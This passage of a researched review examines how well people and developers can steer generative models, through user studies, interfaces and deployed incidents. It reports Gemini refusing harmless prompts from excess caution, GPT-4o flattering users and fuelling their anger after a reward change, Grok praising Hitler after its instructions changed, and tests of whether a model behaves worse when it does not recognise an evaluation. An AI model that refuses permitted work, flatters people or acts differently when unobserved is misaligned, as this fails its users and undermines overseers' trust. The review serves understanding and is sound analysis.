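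Extra attempts helped only a little. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

### How much of the progress was luck

Participants' best attempts scored 23% higher on average than their first on DreamSim, an automatic measure of visual similarity. This doesn't prove that people learned anything, because the best of several attempts usually beats the first by chance. If the scores of five pictures were independent draws from the same distribution, the best would beat the first 80% of the time, but the fifth would beat the first only half the time.

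To estimate how much of participants' improvement was due to chance, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the participants' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With as many attempts as the participants had, GPT-4o achieved 52% of their improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. The 52% may not all be luck, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and extra detail could help by itself. Still, the result suggests that people learned much less from the pictures they saw than their best scores imply.

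Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture the model had made from that prompt. They chose the goal for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. Both figures would be about 50% if the model's pictures fitted the prompts as well as the goals did. People's descriptions apparently improved faster than the pictures did.

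Some of the shortfall is also unavoidable. Even a participant who guessed the original caption word for word would get a somewhat different picture, because the model would start from different noise. Letting participants choose the seed made no significant difference, but they didn't know which seed had produced the goal picture.

### Copying headlines

In a smaller study, 62 people tried to steer five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had rewritten a news headline in a particular style, and participants had to get the model to reproduce this target from the original headline. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one in five of the results. They judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

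The headline study is weaker evidence than the image study. Participants couldn't use words from the goal headline unless the original also contained them. This rule stopped them from dictating the answer, but it also ruled out one of the most natural ways to control text, which is to ask for a specific word. The average satisfaction rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, close to the midpoint.

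### Choosing pictures instead of describing them

Vafa and colleagues also tested an interface that needs only one prompt. The program generates a picture, then makes two variations by slightly changing the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt. The user picks one of them or keeps the current picture, then sees two more variations. In one version, reinforcement learning sets the size of the changes based on the round and whether the user accepted a suggestion in the previous round.

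The test had 500 participants and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model. Some goals came from ordinary captions, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to put into words. The table shows how much DreamSim similarity to the goal rose on average from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first.

| Method | Gain, captions | Gain, tiles | Last closer, captions | Last closer, tiles |
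|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 | 55% | 56% |
| Suggested images, random changes | 0.040 | 0.053 | 62% | 67% |
| Suggested images, learned changes | 0.053 | 0.072 | 74% | 71% |

Choosing among images led to more than twice as much improvement as using text when the program had learned how large to make the changes, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as much when the changes were random.

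The comparison somewhat favours the new interface, because people choosing among images can always keep the current one, while people rewriting a prompt may end with a worse picture than they had earlier. Letting people in the text condition submit their best picture would have been fairer.

*The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), an MIT thesis by one of the study's researchers, develops this into a general framework for designing and optimising such interfaces. Bentley calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering.

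### Whether copying is a fair test

Participants had to copy one target picture, which is stricter than most real tasks. The clerk, for example, would accept hundreds of different pictures of a card and a parcel. The 60% dissatisfaction rate therefore doesn't show how often everyday requests fail. The comparison between text and suggested images is more informative because both groups did the same task.

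In another respect copying is easier than real work, because the goal is on the screen. In real work, people often decide what they want only after seeing a draft. In *PaperBanana-Interact* (Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers used an AI system to make a diagram for one of their own papers. Nine said the first draft had changed or shaped their idea of how to present the work. The copying test can't measure how well a model helps someone find an aim, and a model could be good at that even if it is bad at reproducing a fixed target.

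The results also depend on what people know about the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try to recreate stock images with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3. These targets didn't come from the models, so a poor match could reflect the model's inability to produce the image, the person's failure to steer it there, or both. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which removes much of the chance variation between images.

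People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that gain. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3. People evidently learn something by trial and error, even if chance explains much of the improvement in Vafa and colleagues' test.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, which erased 58% of the gain. Blind rewriting looked useful in Vafa and colleagues' test because only the best result counted, whereas this experiment counted every prompt. The rewriting may also have overridden details that users had chosen on purpose.

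### Newer models and editing by conversation

Participants in Vafa and colleagues' main study used image models from 2022 to 2024 and got a new picture with every prompt. Newer models can edit the previous picture, so a user can ask for one change while trying to keep the rest. The 14 researchers in Wu and colleagues' study edited diagrams this way, typically for five turns. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 5, and 12 of them preferred the final diagram to the first draft. However, 29% complained that the system had failed to preserve earlier changes, and 43% that the diagram had become uglier. The study had no comparison group, and all the participants worked for the same organisation.

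Wu and colleagues then measured these problems with simulated users. A language model played a user with about 12 requirements for a diagram and asked for one missing feature per turn, for up to five turns. The quality score reflects how the diagram compares with one the researchers drew.

| Model editing its own draft | Requirements met | Quality | Requests fulfilled, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
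| Nano Banana Pro | 18% → 39% | 22 → 13 | 21% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 25% → 53% | 42 → 26 | 16% |

Both models did more of what the user asked for, but the diagrams got worse. When the simulated user made three requests at a time, GPT-Image-2 met 89% of the requirements and its quality score fell to 22, a decline that would be missed by counting only the requests it fulfilled.

In Wu and colleagues' own system, a critic model checks each revision against all earlier requests. The system raised the quality score of its drafts from 50 to 61, but it still undid 13% of the requests it had already fulfilled. These scores may favour the system because Gemini 3.1 Pro served as its language model, played the user and judged the diagrams. A human judge also preferred its diagrams to those edited by Nano Banana Pro in 81% of cases.

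*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the copying task on newer image models, with an AI giving the instructions. The targets were mostly charts and geometric figures, with some photographs. With GPT-5.2 giving up to ten rounds of instructions, Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana tended to get closer to the target, while GPT-Image-1.5 ended further away than it started in about a third of cases.

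Hakimov and colleagues conclude that the instruction-giver matters more than the image model, but the ratings by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the only AI judge that hadn't also given instructions, don't support this. Replacing Qwen3-VL with GPT-5.2 as the instruction-giver raised Claude's average rating by 0.74 points out of 10 when Gemini made the images, but by only 0.03 when GPT-Image-1.5 did. With GPT-5.2 giving the instructions, switching between the two image models changed the average by 0.99 points. The AI judges' ratings are also doubtful, because people scored the copies substantially lower, and the best AI judge agreed with people on whether the first or last picture was closer to the original only 61% of the time.

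### Sliders, labels and sketches

A slider lets users adjust a model's output without having to find the right words. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, built sliders for text using activation steering. Their program has Qwen3.5-4B write 30 replies to the same prompt, finds the directions in which the replies' activations vary most, and has another model name those directions. A slider labelled "Formality", for example, then sets the steering strength in the direction with that name.

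Sixteen people revised texts with sliders that adjust attributes of the text, and with ordinary prompts. The sliders cut the average time per task from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes and the median effort rating from 6 to 2 out of 7. Participants rated their success at 6 with both methods. They wanted to adjust these attributes, but 15 of the 16 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant couldn't describe the storm scene they wanted, but found that a slider called "Dissonance" fitted it.

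Participants were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. This is to be expected, since activation steering has side effects. Thirteen participants used a view that highlighted the changes, which at least made side effects visible.

*ScoreDial* (2026) tests whether sliders for images have the intended effect. Fifteen people rated how slip-resistant a tyre looked in 40 generated pictures, without knowing the value requested for each. A second test used the translucency of soap. The requested value explained 67% of the variation in average ratings for tyres and 79% for soap. The sliders clearly worked, but these percentages don't show that they were fully calibrated, because a slider whose results were always one point too low would get the same percentage.

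Other interfaces let people point or draw. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had participants recreate a target image using either sliders or grids of example images, and reports that the grids gave users more control. In *ControlGUI* (2025), designers of app screens felt more in control when they could add a rough layout sketch to the prompt, similar to how ControlNet lets people guide image generation with a sketch.

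*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to test language models without users. A program scores the original text, the goal and the output on several attributes, then divides the error into miscalibration and side effects. The test gives equal weight to common goals, such as making text longer and more formal, and rare ones, such as making it shorter but more formal. Reinforcement learning reduced the overall error, but side effects remained.

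### Feeling in control and being in control

Most of these interface studies rely on what users report. In *GenTune* (2025), which let designers refine a picture by selecting labels from its prompt, one participant said "I finally felt like I was controlling the AI". Another noticed that a building they liked had disappeared after an edit. Users of the slider-based editor in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) valued being able to adjust or undo a change themselves. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that people felt more capable of getting what they wanted when an image generator drew out their intentions before producing a picture.

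Users' sense of control matters, but it depends on more than accuracy. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), six of eight users mentioned control over the process when asked what gave them a sense of agency. An interface can therefore feel better without bringing the output closer to the user's goal. Mallavarapu and Gu's participants felt equally successful with sliders and prompts, but nobody else rated their texts, so the study can't show whether they were equally successful.

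People may overestimate their control over a model. Someone who tries five prompts and keeps the best picture sees real improvement, but may credit all of it to skill when blind rewriting would have achieved half. People also tend to assume that a model shares their preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make economic choices and to predict what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. The experiment involved delegating a decision rather than steering a model, so it is only indirect evidence.

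Researchers could use the copying task to test directly whether people's sense of control matches their results. After each attempt, they could ask participants how close they think they came and how much control they felt, then compare the answers with separate raters' scores for the same pictures.

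## What deployed systems show

Each participant in the studies above steered a model for themselves, but in a product, other people have already steered the model before the user types anything. The developer has trained it, and a business may have added a system prompt. One change to the training or the system prompt can alter the replies to millions of people. The best-documented examples come from companies' own accounts, most of which they published after something had gone wrong.

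### One feature turned up for everybody

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours after amplifying one of the model's internal features, which responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the bridge then appeared in answers to unrelated requests. When a user asked how to spend 10 dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

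Anthropic intended this, to show that its researchers could find a feature and alter it. The announcement called the alteration "precise" and "surgical", which describes the intervention well but not its effects. An evaluation that checked only for mentions of the bridge would have scored the model highly, even though users who asked how to spend 10 dollars were told to pay the bridge toll.

Five months later, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested the same model using 29 features related to social bias and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on two knowledge tests was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The usable range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

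Within that range, the features did affect the model's output, though not always as their labels suggested. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, more than five times the effect of the feature labelled as concerning immigration. Anthropic had labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and it concluded that those texts need not match a feature's effect on the output. Galeone and colleagues later found a similar mismatch.

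Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives" feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test, although the first may slightly reduce accuracy on it. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions. The program steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some of the odd effects may have occurred because steering distorted how the model read the question. In a preliminary comparison, prompting was about as targeted as feature steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes.

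Developers now also use activation steering to test models before release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test, to see whether the model would behave worse if it did not recognise the test. Side effects matter less here because no customer receives the steered model's replies, but they still complicate the result, since worse behaviour could come from general damage to the model. As a control, testers can steer with random vectors of the same size and compare the results.

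### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Three weeks later, it stopped the app from generating pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

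The developer had set a default for an attribute, and the default overrode users who had specified that attribute. It should not apply to a request such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", which already specifies the attribute. In the terms of the earlier sections, the tuning damaged calibration for some requests, and the refusals prevented users from getting other pictures with the obvious prompt.

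Raghavan thanks users for their feedback but doesn't describe Google's own testing before the launch. He also doesn't make clear whether the "tuning" changed the model's training, the users' prompts or both, so his explanation is of limited use to other developers who want to avoid the same mistake. He is candid, though, that he can't promise Gemini will never again produce embarrassing or offensive results, only that Google will act when it finds a problem.

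### An update that did well in tests

OpenAI's account of its failure is much more detailed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

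The update combined several changes, including a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. That caution is justified, because separating the causes would require retraining the model without each change in turn.

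OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update had generally looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared because OpenAI says such trials rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up ratings were also part of the new reward. The same problem arises when one classifier first selects the formal letters and then grades them. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will do well in a test that measures approval. The testers' unease was a better guide because it didn't come from those ratings.

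By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the old model, which took about 24 hours. Changing a system prompt is quicker than replacing a model for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics looked good.

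### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Both failures of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, came from text added to the model's context, not from retraining. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt without authorisation. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). Users noticed because the replies were public and unrelated to the questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same topic.

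Chatbot replies usually vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded the answer. xAI confirmed that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the employee or explain the motive.

To users, the effect of the xAI employee's prompt change looked much like Golden Gate Claude, because both models kept bringing up one subject whatever the topic. Nobody could have told from the replies alone that Anthropic had changed its model's activations while the xAI employee had changed a prompt.

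xAI promised three reforms, which IT-Online lists: publishing Grok's system prompts, preventing employees from changing them without review, and a team to monitor the replies around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, and the site *Groks instructies* reproduces the statement in full. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to a separate piece of code began adding a set of old instructions to Grok's context. xAI staff saw bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., after some 16 hours.

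The company then removed parts of the instructions and checked how the replies changed, to find which lines were responsible. It blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". On a thread full of hate speech, the second line, which sounds like ordinary style advice, let whoever had posted there set the tone of Grok's replies.

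Removing a line and watching the output change is better evidence of cause than Google or OpenAI offered, but xAI stated its conclusion without giving the results. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The old instructions and the new prompt may both have contributed.

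The reforms from May were poorly suited to this failure. A published system prompt doesn't reveal text that another program adds by mistake, and a test of the bot run before that program changed wouldn't reveal it either. The failure also led to a later problem with a newer model, Grok 4. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when someone asked the model for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. xAI changed the prompt again.

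### Why incident reports give no failure rates

None of these accounts gives the share of replies that went wrong. The examples that circulated came from people who noticed something strange and posted it, and nobody counted the ordinary replies. Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. People notice at once when an answer about baseball brings up genocide, but a flattering reply may please the person who gets it, and a chatbot that became slightly less frank might never prompt an incident report. Controls that worked don't prompt reports either, so a list of incidents can't show whether system prompts are more or less reliable than training.

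The cases do show that a serious failure can pass a large company's tests and reach the public within hours. Scale makes this likely even for rare faults. In 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A fault that affected one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people in a week. If the same fraction of conversations failed, a test of 300 random conversations would miss the fault 97% of the time. Public use therefore becomes part of the testing. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gives the company's monitoring of Grok on X as an example of evaluation in real-world conditions.

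The companies also wrote the accounts themselves, and blaming an unauthorised employee or old code is convenient for them. Their explanations may still be true, but the times and quoted instructions deserve more confidence than the stated causes.

### What users can set in late 2026

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that one default could not suit everybody and promised users more control. ChatGPT now has several personalities, including Professional, Friendly and Cynical, as well as separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can also write custom instructions, which are standing requests that ChatGPT applies to their conversations. Developers who build on these models get stricter tools. Providers' wording shows how much they are prepared to promise:

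| Control | Who sets it | What the provider says |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, emoji and similar settings | User | ChatGPT "will try to follow" them |
| Effort level | User or business | "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" |
| Maximum number of tokens | Business | A hard limit |
| Structured output | Business | Matches the schema, barring refusals and interruptions |

Providers of deployed systems make firm promises only about properties that a program can enforce during sampling. Their other promises depend on how the model has learned to respond to requests.

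The first row comes from OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. The settings offer only "more", "default" and "less", so a user can't ask for a particular degree of warmth. For less warmth, OpenAI specifies a more neutral tone and names two side effects to avoid, changes in length and completeness. Anybody could test whether length stays the same by asking the same question 20 times under each setting and counting the words. OpenAI's help page gives no success rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* offers encouraging evidence, though not a measurement, from a reporter who used the settings for a weekend and found that they worked as described.

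OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's personalities govern how it talks to the user and not necessarily the documents it writes. If the clerk selects Professional and asks for an apology letter, ChatGPT should take the letter's tone from the request and its context rather than from the personality. A saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can also weaken or override the personality. A business sets its own chatbot's personality in the system instructions, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* states the same limit for emails, code and JSON. The parcel company would have to ask for formal letters separately and test whether its instructions still hold when a customer asks for something different.

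Effort levels control how much work a model does before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five, from low to max. On Claude Fable 5.2, the setting barely changes reply length, and Anthropic recommends asking for a shorter reply in the prompt. The same level name can mean different things on different models. Docker, whose software works with several companies' models, lists six levels for OpenAI's newer models and four for Google's Gemini 3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at a given level than Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic tells customers to retest the levels on their own tasks instead of carrying old settings over.

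Lowering a model's effort setting to save money can also weaken other kinds of control, including how well the model follows instructions. On long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort, and Anthropic recommends high effort for strict instruction following. FutureSearch found a similar problem with the older Claude Opus 4.6, which, in one task, ignored instructions about when and how to search the web at effort levels below medium.

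Providers make their strongest promise about structured output. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* lists the same two exceptions as Anthropic's documentation. The version from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, doesn't support some constraints, including minimum and maximum values for numbers. The parcel company can therefore require the length of a delay to be a whole number, but it needs its own program to reject a delay of minus three days.
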